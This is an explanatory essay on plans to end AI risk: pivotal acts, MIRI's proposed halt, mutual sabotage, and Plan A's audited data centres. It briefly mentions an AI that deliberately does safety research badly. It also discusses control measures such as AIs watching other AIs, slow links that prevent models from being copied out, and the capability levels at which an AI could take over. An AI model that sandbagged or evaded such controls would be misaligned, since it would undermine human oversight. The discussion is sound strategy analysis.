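Later in 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, described a process in much more detail. He was addressing what he called the deployment problem, the question of what developers should do if they are about to build an AI that is extremely powerful and possibly dangerous. Hurrying may cause a catastrophe, but waiting may let someone less careful cause one instead. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares this to a race in which a single mine can kill all the runners. Karnofsky hopes that careful developers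 and governments will together be strong enough at every stage to contain the careless ones.

*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) works through an example with two imaginary organizations. Magma is a company that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. IAIA is an agency that monitors AI projects, and could be anything from a private charity to a body created by treaty. Karnofsky assumes both mean well, are competent and trust each other.

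In the first phase, nobody has an AI that is both transformative and safe. Magma focuses on alignment and protects its models from theft. It also makes deals with its competitors, such as mergers or shared ownership, so they have less reason to race, though Karnofsky notes that such deals might break competition law. The agency checks what other companies are building and how they test it.

The second phase begins when Magma has a powerful system it can trust. It uses the system to repair security flaws, look for signs of rogue AI and develop better alignment methods. The agency can then insist that every new model do at least as well in safety tests as one built with the best methods known. The third phase begins when there is little risk that anyone will deploy misaligned AI.

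Karnofsky wants Magma to publish methods that make AI safer but keep its models' weights secret (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model). He thinks it should share other information only with careful people. For example, a demonstration of what a new model can do might help a regulator understand the danger, but it might also give a careless developer ideas. He recommends that companies start practising these decisions early, because he expects their first attempts to be clumsy.

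The plan is specific enough to ask what happens when somebody refuses to cooperate:

| Measure | Who takes it | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and audits | Companies and the agency | They lose the agency's endorsement, and governments may penalize them or shut them down |
| Access to the best safe AI products | Developers and governments | Countries that reject monitoring may have to do without |
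| Remote monitoring or shutdown of AI chips | Chip makers, and countries that agree to give each other access | The plan doesn't specify |
| Stopping a dangerous project when milder measures fail | Governments | They may face threats, cyberattacks or military action |

The last row largely supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that a process would need force. Karnofsky writes that governments might have to suppress dangerous AI worldwide by any means necessary, perhaps with surveillance tools or weapons that Magma's AI helped to develop. As a last resort, he would consider deploying an AI with a real risk of catastrophic misalignment if standing by seemed more dangerous. His process therefore still allows for something like a pivotal act, but governments would do most of the enforcement, with advice from an outside agency. He also says that worldwide monitoring could face major political and technical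 problems, which he doesn't try to solve.

Another weakness is the assumed length of Magma's lead. Even the shortest lead Karnofsky considers, six months, is longer than real companies have usually had. A company with a more typical lead would have to win over several competitors before it had a trusted AI to offer them. Karnofsky found the situation nerve-wracking even if making AI safe took only about 10 percent more effort, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

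### A pivotal act "by a thousand cuts"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put less weight on any single leader in two essays from March 2025. The first, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes three abilities that developers, governments and others can improve: building more capable AI safely (safety progress), telling how dangerous an AI is (risk evaluation), and holding back AI development when necessary (capability restraint).

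In his model, each developer has a most capable AI so far, *c*, and a most capable AI that it could build safely, *s*. The world avoids disaster only if

*c*ᵢ ≤ *s*ᵢ for every developer *i*.

If nine developers out of ten make great progress on safety, the tenth can still cause a catastrophe. A commenter on the second essay raised this problem by asking whose limits the model described, since everyone's survival depends on all the developers. Carlsmith answered that the first essay had discussed the importance of multiple actors. If survival depends on every developer, the small contributions that matter most are those that all of them can use. A cheap, published safety method can raise *s* for everybody, while one that only the best laboratory can use does little for the weakest. Someone still has to restrain a developer that ignores such methods.

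Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety* that people should use AI for this work as much as they safely can. He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI helps developers build still more capable AI. In the other, people use safe AI to improve the three security factors, which gives them safe access to stronger AI that they can use to improve the factors again. The second loop has to either stay ahead of the first or hold it back. AI could help hold back the first loop by finding deals that rival countries would accept, or by making inspections more reliable without exposing the inspected company's secrets.

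Carlsmith thinks that looking for one pivotal act can mislead people about what has to improve. A very large number of actions by different people and AI systems might make the world safe even if none was dramatic. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" and credits the point to Christiano.

Carlsmith's plan works best if there is a "sweet spot" in which AI is powerful enough to improve the security factors radically but still can't take over, given people's precautions. Yudkowsky argued against pivotal weak acts on the grounds that *P*, the level of power an AI needs to stop everyone else, is well above *S*, the highest level at which it is harmless. Carlsmith's sweet spot can lie below *P* because no single AI has to stop everyone. Precautions also raise *S*, since an AI that could take over a poorly defended world might fail in a well-defended one.

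The sweet spot might not last long. If it covers three doublings of capability, it lasts three years if capability doubles yearly but only three months if it doubles monthly. Carlsmith also takes seriously that the sweet spot might not exist, or that people might not be able to make good use of it. They might be unable to judge an AI's safety research, or the AI might deliberately do that research badly while working well on everything else.

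If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, Carlsmith suggests doing it in the sweet spot, when AI can make the best use of the time gained. But he acknowledges that anyone who promises to race to the brink of danger and then slow down gives others reason to doubt the promise. He adds that slowing down once may not use up people's capacity for restraint. It could make a later slowdown easier, because governments and companies would have practice and some of the institutions they need.

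### Force, capability, coordination and time

A process involving many institutions needs less force than a pivotal act only where people cooperate. Ten willing countries can install pulse devices without threatening anyone, but an eleventh that refuses may be as hard to deal with as it would be for a company acting alone. A large alliance's threats could be more credible than a company's, so it might have to carry out fewer of them. A gradual takeoff gives countries more evidence that might persuade them to join, but it also gives strong AI to countries that refuse, which they can use to resist.

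Sharing the work among institutions more clearly reduces how capable their AI needs to be. If a government lets inspectors into its data centres, the inspectors don't need an AI that can break in. Companies can also make many computers more secure with existing methods. A gradual takeoff helps because useful, weaker systems are available for some time before anyone has the most dangerous ones, though the weaker systems may not be good at safety work.

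A process involving many institutions needs much more coordination than a pivotal act. A project acting alone has to keep the loyalty of its staff and perhaps its government, whereas a process needs the cooperation of most of the states and companies that control large amounts of computing power. Gradual progress can make this harder because more developers have time to catch up, though it may also make some of them more willing to cooperate. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until "shared safety bars are established". Pachocki also wanted governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority. His statement is evidence that leading developers can come to want such a process, but Sloan expected international coordination to be a challenge.

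A process also takes longer than a single act, and extra time is the main thing a gradual takeoff provides. But there may be no clear signal to act during that time. Barak suspects in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that people will recognize AGI only in retrospect, as they do with recessions. Karnofsky's second phase might then have no obvious beginning, and an agency waiting for it could start too late.

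Institutions can, however, start preparing before takeoff. Eight years of preparation followed by a six-month takeoff would give them more time than a two-year takeoff that started tomorrow. But starting early would mean agreeing on burdensome measures before seeing most of the evidence a gradual takeoff would provide.

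## What do MIRI and other strategists propose now?

MIRI now wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI through an international agreement, instead of relying on an aligned AI to stop it. It came to think that nobody would solve alignment in time, and it found officials and the public more receptive to its warnings than it had expected. Gradual takeoff was not among its stated reasons. Other strategists want rival states to deter one another, or the United States and China to slow down together. Some still discuss a plan in which one country, rather than one company, wins.

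### From one project to many governments

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky accepted that a complete worldwide halt would remove the deadline, but he didn't treat one as realistic. Nine months later, in March 2023, he called for one in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which responded to an open letter asking for a six-month pause. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, and he wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it.

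He thought six months was far too short. Getting from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years. In the same article he wrote that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill literally everyone, could easily take at least half as long. A ban might therefore have to last 30 years or more.

This is about as drastic as melting the world's GPUs, but it relies on governments instead of an AI that nobody knows how to build safely.

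In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced a change of plan. MIRI's first priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. That May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) said the objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) considered a catastrophe on the scale of extinction "extremely likely" unless governments did something of this kind.

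### Why did MIRI change course?

Until shortly before the 2024 update, MIRI had much more hope in what it called an "AI-alignment-mediated solution" to the spread of AGI. The 2017 strategy, in which the first aligned AI does a few tasks that end the danger, was one such solution. MIRI gives two reasons for losing interest in it.

One reason is that MIRI's hope of a technical solution had declined. Soares had already judged in December 2020 that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected, which suggested to them that developers might need few or no further discoveries to build an AI that could destroy the world. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

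The other reason is that people listened. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons.

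The case for government intervention depends mostly on the belief that alignment will not be solved in time. One reader of the update worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research appeared to make progress. Another participant, defending MIRI's approach in a reply, was comfortable relying on this belief and said that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

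Another reader disputed the premise that alignment is extremely hard. The reader estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it, and alignment might similarly look hopeless until somebody finds the right concepts. The reader thought a solution within ten years was possible. That is a reason to doubt that alignment is extremely hard, but it is a weaker objection to a halt. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within nine years, a solution that takes ten has at best an even chance of arriving first.

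MIRI's second reason is somewhat connected to gradual progress. ChatGPT alarmed people years before anyone had built an AI that could kill them, and Christiano had expected weaker systems to come first. But MIRI drew no conclusion about takeoff from this, and a chatbot can frighten a government even if AI capabilities jump suddenly later.

MIRI was still pessimistic. It thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, though more likely than any other plan it knew of. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better at research than campaigning and should aim its technical arguments at scientific advisers, regulators and the people who run AI laboratories.

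### Do Yudkowsky and Soares still want a pivotal act?

According to another footnote to the update, Yudkowsky and Soares both believe that humans should not try to align a superhuman AI at their present level of intelligence. They want people to use a halt to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading human minds, and let the smarter people who result work on alignment. Soares also thinks that regulators would find it hard to tell when AI had become safe enough to resume development, and that enhancing people would be far less risky and its success much easier to recognize.

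Raising human intelligence was one of Yudkowsky's original examples of a pivotal act. Bensinger's version starts with an AGI that helps create uploaded human minds, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to block AGI so that people have time to create the uploads without it.

They object to building the necessary AI now, but that objection doesn't rule out using an aligned AI for a pivotal act if somebody had one. MIRI also kept the original goal, and its update mentions a possible new "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period".

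### An off switch, then a halt

In May 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team developed the idea of an off switch in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda with about 400 open questions. An off switch would let governments monitor AI development and stop it on demand. The team thinks even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be able to carry one out. The same monitoring would help against terrorists. Governments would eventually use the switch, and the halt would last until researchers could justify resuming, possibly decades later.

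The team compared this with three other futures. In a US National Project, the American government races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide. Light-Touch continues roughly the current approach, with private companies and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening to interfere with it. The team rated the risk of four kinds of disaster in each:

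| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's judgements of how dangerous each future would be if it came about. They don't include how likely each future is, which matters most for the halt because the team lists it as difficult to implement. The team also calls the halt "not a complete strategy", since people would still have to make AI safe.

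In November 2025 the team followed the agenda with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and restricts dangerous research. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian government.

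Limits on training would, on their own, become less effective as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI. To keep the limits working for the 30 years or more that Yudkowsky had in mind, governments would have to keep lowering them or slow research on algorithms too.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. In 2022, Yudkowsky used much the same claim to argue that the first project with an aligned AGI must stop all the others. The agreement instead prohibits everyone from building superhuman AI, so there would be no such project to stop the others.

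Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, is meant as an illustration, since its drafters aren't policymakers and don't know international law well. They expect governments to spread its provisions over several treaties.

### Could rival states hold each other back?

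In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of restraint that, unlike a halt, doesn't require countries that distrust one another to agree. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the leading powers are already in this situation. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of their strategy, states should also keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and invest in making AI chips at home.

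MAIM would deter the sort of project that might carry out a pivotal act. A careful government that was months from using an aligned AI to end the danger would look to its rivals like a government about to dominate them, so they would have the same reason to attack it as a reckless one.

Deterrence also depends on takeoff being slow enough. If a rival needs three months to notice a breakthrough, agree on a response and carry it out, it can stop a project that takes a year to turn the breakthrough into overwhelming power, but not one that takes six weeks.

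Another difficulty, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, is that security at the leading projects has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to see what is going on and interfere. Today's training runs are easy to see and damage because they need many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. The team also worries that sabotage would escalate into war. Even if the threats work, they delay AI only while states keep making them, and someone would still have to make use of the delay.

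### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, published a much more detailed plan, Plan A, in *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan's six authors thought people couldn't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until the world was ready. *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In its scenario, "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments" delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

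Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles that month in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would ban intelligence explosions, so that AI keeps improving at roughly its historical pace. Developers would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres. Companies in several countries could then catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began.

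Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes how the plan would be enforced in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and they all operate in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of them. The American and Chinese governments would put inspectors in the factories, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. The planners expect to find about 98.5 percent of the chips. They estimate that a government that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

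The two countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the best human experts, and put billions of copies to work on alignment. These AIs don't have to be fully aligned, because they stay in data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. In effect, Plan A would have the world stop for several years in Carlsmith's "sweet spot", where AI is very useful but can't yet take over.

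Plan A thus makes gradual takeoff a policy goal rather than a forecast. Kokotajlo expects that without a deal, AI research will probably become fully automated by the end of 2028 and then accelerate sharply. Even under Plan A, the economy would be growing about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033. If world output grew that much in one year after three years of 3 percent growth, it would have doubled over four years before doubling in a single year, so Plan A would narrowly pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

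Keeping countries level matters more when economies grow this fast. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy 100 percent, the American economy would grow about nine times as much over ten years, and the United States could easily crush China. The planners therefore limit growth as well as AI capability.

Plan A and MIRI's halt differ most over who should solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could do it in a decade, but thinks that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed plausibly could in a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares would wait for enhanced humans, which would probably take much longer, and Alexander doubts that an agreement would last. The nuclear agreement with Iran survived barely two years, and Russia and the United States let the arrangement under START and New START lapse after a few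 decades. Better algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware small enough to hide. MIRI would therefore restrict research, while Plan A requires developers to publish it, which helps safety researchers but also anyone with a hidden data centre.

### What happens if the deal breaks down?

If the world stops just short of an intelligence explosion and keeps building chips, a later race will start with far more computing power. Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Worldwide AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in just under two years and a hundredfold in just under four.

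How much the risk of collapse matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If a slowdown carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe when it holds and a 90 percent risk when it collapses, and one in five collapses, the overall risk is 22 percent. That is a great improvement for someone who expects a 70 percent risk without a deal, but more than double the risk for someone who expects 10 percent. Davidson adds that someone with the lower estimate may also think a shortage of computing power would have prevented a software intelligence explosion, in which case the deal could create a danger that hadn't existed.

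The planners' answer is their fourth principle, mutually assured compute destruction. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or attacking the other's homeland. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. Unlike in the original, both sides agree in advance to make themselves vulnerable, and it would return them roughly to where they stood before the deal. It works only if each side believes that the other would accept losing its most valuable property without starting a war.

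*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* gives one plan author's rough odds of a great future. They are 95 percent for a ten-year slowdown carried out as the scenario describes, 50 percent for a crude one with harsh limits on computing power and no exception for safety research, and 20 percent for racing ahead. If these guesses are about right, how well a slowdown is carried out matters more than whether there is one. A quickly negotiated halt would probably look more like the crude version.

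The planners give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander guessed that the chance of a well-designed pause was 15 percent if the United States decided it wanted one and approached China. China might gain from a delay, since it has said it worries about AI and is losing the race, but China experts in Washington had told him that China rarely agrees to anything. His estimate assumed no frightening accident beforehand, while Plan A begins after several.

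### Slowing down at home first

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The United States could then act without first completing the hardest negotiation, the one with China. The plan also fits the voluntary slowdowns that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped would become common, though a law would bind companies that didn't volunteer.

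His group suggests limiting the share of computing power that a company can use for research, for example to 20 percent, with the rest reserved for customers. If a company now uses half for research, the limit would cut its research computing by 60 percent. But if its total computing power doubles every seven months, its research computing would return to the old level in a little over nine months. Because the limit delays progress only once, the government would have to tighten it repeatedly or restrict total computing power to keep progress slow.

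A country's lead limits how much it can slow down alone. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan C ("burn the lead"), the United States would slow down only as much as it can without letting China overtake it. Kokotajlo thinks the American lead would allow a slowdown of no more than a few months, and he expects alignment to take more than a year even with help from expert AI.

### A country that acts alone

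The US National Project is the closest of these scenarios to the original pivotal act. MIRI's Technical Governance Team based it on stories told by Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In this scenario, the American government would gather the country's AI development into one project, stay ahead of its rivals, and turn its lead into a decisive advantage. It would then control AI development worldwide.

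Supporters of a US government project argue that it is better placed than a company to get far enough ahead. The American lead over China is longer than most recent leads between companies, and a government doesn't risk being stopped by its own police. But the project still needs an aligned AI before its rivals catch up, and those rivals have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would expect them to sabotage it. MIRI's team therefore rates the risks of war and of losing control as high. It considers the project unacceptably dangerous and would rather help governments abandon it in favor of a halt.

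The AI Futures Project calls a similar course Plan B. The United States uses its lead to slow down a little and attacks Chinese AI projects, perhaps by sabotage, to keep them from overtaking. In the group's scenario, this happens because negotiations fail after the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance with a deal. Even people who would much prefer a deal may therefore keep some preparation for acting alone as a fallback.

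### Which proposals keep the aim of a pivotal act?

| Proposal | Who acts | By what means | Whose consent it relies on | Needs an aligned AI? | Needs one project far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act, as first imagined | One project | An AI that stops all the others | The project's own members | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI's halt | A coalition led by the United States and China | Limits on training and research, backed by force | Governments that join | No | No |
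| Mutual sabotage | Each rival state | Threats, cyberattacks, possibly air strikes | Nobody's | No | No, and a large lead undermines it |
| Plan A | The United States and China, then others | Audited data centres and a shared limit on capability | Mainly the two governments | Not at first, but yes by about 2040 | No |
| Slowing down at home | One government and its companies | Limits on computing power for research | That country's lawmakers | No | No, but a national lead helps |
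| US National Project | The American government | Overwhelming AI capability | The American government | Yes | Yes |

MIRI's halt and Plan A are both meant to end the acute risk period, as a pivotal act was, but through governments rather than a lone actor. Whether the halt succeeds depends on what people achieve while it lasts. Plan A has a more definite ending, in which governments would give AIs the final say over things like nuclear missiles around 2040, once researchers are very sure that those AIs are aligned. People would continue to make ordinary policy. An AI would then be guarding humanity against catastrophe, much as in Yudkowsky's 2008 plan, but with the agreement of several governments.

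The US National Project also relies on a single actor, with a state in place of a company. Mutual sabotage and a domestic slowdown would prevent or postpone a dangerous race, but neither includes a step that ends the danger.

Even Plan A leaves most of the world with little say, because two governments would set the terms. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits. He calls their inclusion a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own.

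## Did changed beliefs about takeoff cause the decline?

Changed beliefs about takeoff probably explain why some people lost interest in pivotal acts, but they don't explain why MIRI did. Nobody has measured how many people changed their minds. The evidence is one small survey, a few people's impressions, and what individual strategists have written.

### How common was support for pivotal acts?

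Critch gave the most specific account in April 2022, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. Dozens of people had told him that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to shut down everyone else's projects. Some were joking or exaggerating, but at least a dozen stood by the argument when he pressed them. He didn't think most effective altruists or rationalists (overlapping communities where much of this debate took place) agreed with them. None of the successful AI companies he talked to was convinced either.

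Kulveit, by contrast, said in 2022 that belief in sharp turns and pivotal acts was the orthodox view on LessWrong, and that people there dismissed gentler proposals as unworkable or too optimistic. He and Critch could both be right, because LessWrong's regular writers were only part of the group Critch had in mind. Critch's count may also be too low, since Bensinger thought many believers kept quiet.

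Support for pivotal acts may never have been very high, and many of the people who reject them today may never have supported them. One writer on the EA Forum complained that LessWrong and the effective altruism community had avoided the idea for years. The writer thought most people on LessWrong and many effective altruists would have found it obvious that if many groups deploy AGI, at least one will destroy the world, but that they hadn't gone on to conclude that one of the first groups would have to stop AGI from spreading. The term "pivotal act" became common only after MIRI published its conversations in 2021, and Critch criticized the idea within months.

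The closest thing to a survey is *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (Krakovna, 2022), which reports what eight members of the team thought of the arguments in *AGI Ruin*. The need for a pivotal act was one of the four claims they disagreed with most. They accepted that somebody has to end the acute risk period, but not that a small number of actors would do it in one step.

One respondent mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and objected only that the word "act" suggests a single fast move, when a strategy carried out at a human pace would probably be enough. Another thought people could end the danger without having an AGI do it. The harshest critic rejected the idea of a tiny group being responsible for saving the world. This respondent expected a tiny group to create the danger by trying to build an extremely ambitious AGI while most of humanity would prefer more limited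 systems.

None of their comments on this claim mentions how fast AI will improve. But the team listed seven questions behind its most divisive disagreements, including whether capabilities would increase smoothly, how hard global cooperation is, and how powerful an AI has to be to save the world. One respondent expected AI development to get "very crazy very fast" once AI reached roughly human level. Krakovna sorted the answers to each question separately, from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't tell whether that person also rejected pivotal acts.

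A reader asked whether the team thought a pivotal act was unnecessary or disliked the mentality behind it. A team member replied that they mainly thought it was unnecessary. Most of them thought a small group was unlikely to need to change everything with a single action, though they also shared some of Critch's objections.

Eight people at one company can't represent the whole field, and the survey covers only one moment. About a year later, Krakovna guessed that the team's views were much the same or had moved slightly further toward disagreement, but she hadn't repeated the survey. She had hoped other groups would run it too, and a few people asked for the template, but as far as she could tell nobody did. So there is no count of supporters from both before and after people changed their minds about takeoff.

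Support can also fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers support pivotal acts, and then 900 more join the field, 10 percent of whom support them. Support falls from 60 percent to 15 percent even though all the original supporters still hold their view. Something like this may have happened. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky for LessWrong, observed that most people in AI companies' safety groups lean toward Christiano's side. If those groups have grown faster than MIRI and its circle, the average view has moved toward his.

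### What does each explanation predict?

People might have lost interest in pivotal acts because they came to expect a gradual takeoff, accepted the legitimacy objection, or gave up hope of aligning an AI in time. These explanations make different predictions about people who expect a fast takeoff.

If changed beliefs about takeoff caused the decline, people who still expect a fast takeoff should still support a pivotal act, and support should return if more people come to expect one. If the legitimacy objection caused it, critics should reject the act even if they think one project will get far ahead of the others. If pessimism about alignment caused it, even people who expect a fast takeoff should drop the plan, because they would think no project could build the AI it requires.

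Optimism about alignment can reduce support too. A pivotal act saves the world only if the careful project's AI is aligned and at least one later AI would not have been. If the careful project succeeds at alignment with probability *a*, and each of *n* later projects succeeds independently with probability *b*, the chance of this is

*a* × (1 − *b*^*n*).

Suppose there are five later projects. If alignment is so hard that *a* is 2 percent and *b* is practically zero, the act has a 2 percent chance of saving the world. If *a* is 60 percent and *b* is 50 percent, the chance is 58 percent. If alignment is so easy that *a* is 99 percent and *b* is 98 percent, the chance is about 10 percent. The act looks best to people who think alignment is hard but not hopeless, so someone can lose interest in it by coming to think alignment is either harder or easier than that.

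At least one person seems to have become more optimistic. A LessWrong commenter had argued that AI companies ignored warnings because taking them seriously would ruin their business. The commenter later put the chance of avoiding doom at 75 to 80 percent, mainly because human values now seemed easier to learn and methods for controlling AI had begun to produce useful results.

Kulveit considered this one of the main sources of disagreement. He thought people who expect doom by default may favour acts that make the outcome less predictable, since they have little to lose, while slightly more optimistic people find the same acts much less attractive. Bensinger replied that he thought a good outcome required many particular things to go right, so he compared a pivotal act to a very specific key for a very specific lock rather than a desperate gamble.

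The number of supporters also depends on how the question is asked. Scott Alexander pointed out that a project that finds it can destroy all its competitors should conclude that takeoff is fast and that regulation has failed. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff could therefore agree that such a project should act, while thinking it very unlikely that one will exist. They would say no if asked whether humanity needs a pivotal act, but yes if asked whether a project in that position should carry one out.

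### Where do the main participants stand?

The table shows what seven participants have said about takeoff and pivotal acts. The newest figure for Christiano's view of takeoff is second-hand, from a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. A dash means the person doesn't seem to have published a view on that point.

| Person | View of takeoff | Objection to a pivotal act | Position since 2025 |
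|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2018 essay: probably gradual. 2026 comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*: only a 40 percent chance of a slow takeoff | June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky: looking for one decisive act leads to unrealistic plans | November 2026 interview with Patel: companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure them |
| Critch | – | April 2022, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*: planning one does harm, and outsiders can help instead | – |
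| Kulveit | 2022 exchange with Bensinger: hopes for smooth change | Same exchange: planned acts have only a small chance of being the solution | – |
| Kosoy | Review for LessWrong's look back at 2022: a fairly fast takeoff is plausible | Same review: the term assumes too much and starts political arguments | – |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 discussion with Erdil: an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not | – | July 2026, *AI 2040*: the United States and China should delay superintelligence together |
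| Bensinger | 2022 exchange with Kulveit: a sudden takeoff is very likely | None in that exchange: most of humanity's hope lies in such an act | – |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano: nearly certain to be fast by Christiano's test | January 2024 MIRI update: people at their present level of intelligence should not try to align a superhuman AI | 2025 book with Soares: nobody should build superhuman AI |

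In 2022 these writers' positions on pivotal acts matched their views of takeoff fairly well. Bensinger and Yudkowsky expected sudden change and thought somebody had to carry out a pivotal act, while Christiano and Kulveit expected or hoped for smoother change and did not think one was necessary. Kosoy traced at least eight of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky partly to takeoff speed, including both of those about pivotal acts. Eli Tyre, another LessWrong writer, thought that good outcomes depend more on pivotal acts the sharper takeoff is, while in a smooth takeoff people can gradually gain time and safety.

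Views on takeoff match views on pivotal acts less well after 2022. If the 2026 comment is accurate, Christiano now leans toward a fast takeoff, but he hasn't called for a pivotal act. This is only weak evidence against the takeoff explanation, because a takeoff that is fast by his economic test needn't put one project far ahead of its rivals.

Kokotajlo is more confident than Christiano that an intelligence explosion is coming, yet he now recommends Plan A rather than the single project he looked to in 2019 to end the danger. He worries about concentrated power. In an 80,000 Hours interview, he said that if up to five companies each run millions of copies of their few smartest AIs, about ten minds could end up deciding almost everything. He also expects alignment to take longer than the United States could wait without losing its lead. The legitimacy objection, pessimism about alignment,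 or both could explain his position.

Yudkowsky's case is the clearest evidence against the takeoff explanation. He gave up on having an aligned AI carry out a pivotal act, but never said that he had come to expect a gradual takeoff. MIRI instead cited pessimism about alignment and a better public reception than it had expected. Pessimism alone doesn't explain the timing, because Yudkowsky was already very pessimistic in 2022, when he argued that a pivotal act was necessary. In 2023, however, a government ban began to seem less hopeless than the alternatives.

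Soares's example also helps separate pessimism from the legitimacy objection. He thought legitimacy limited what a group should do after a pivotal act, but did not rule out the act itself. He turned to supporting a halt because he doubted that people could align the necessary AI.

The legitimacy explanation is harder to test in Critch's case, because he didn't say how fast he expected takeoff to be. His warnings about distrust and racing don't depend on a gradual takeoff, but outsiders can only help with regulation, as he hopes they will, if they have time.

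Bensinger fits the takeoff explanation best. He expected sudden change, supported a pivotal act, and said that his support followed from that expectation. But he also expected even careful developers to fail by default, so expecting a fast takeoff can lead someone to think a pivotal act is necessary without making them confident that it will work.

Some people who expect rapid progress have returned to the idea of one actor pulling ahead, though they usually mean a country. Aschenbrenner, for example, wants the United States to get superintelligence first. This is roughly what the takeoff explanation predicts, but a search for only the phrase "pivotal act" would miss it.

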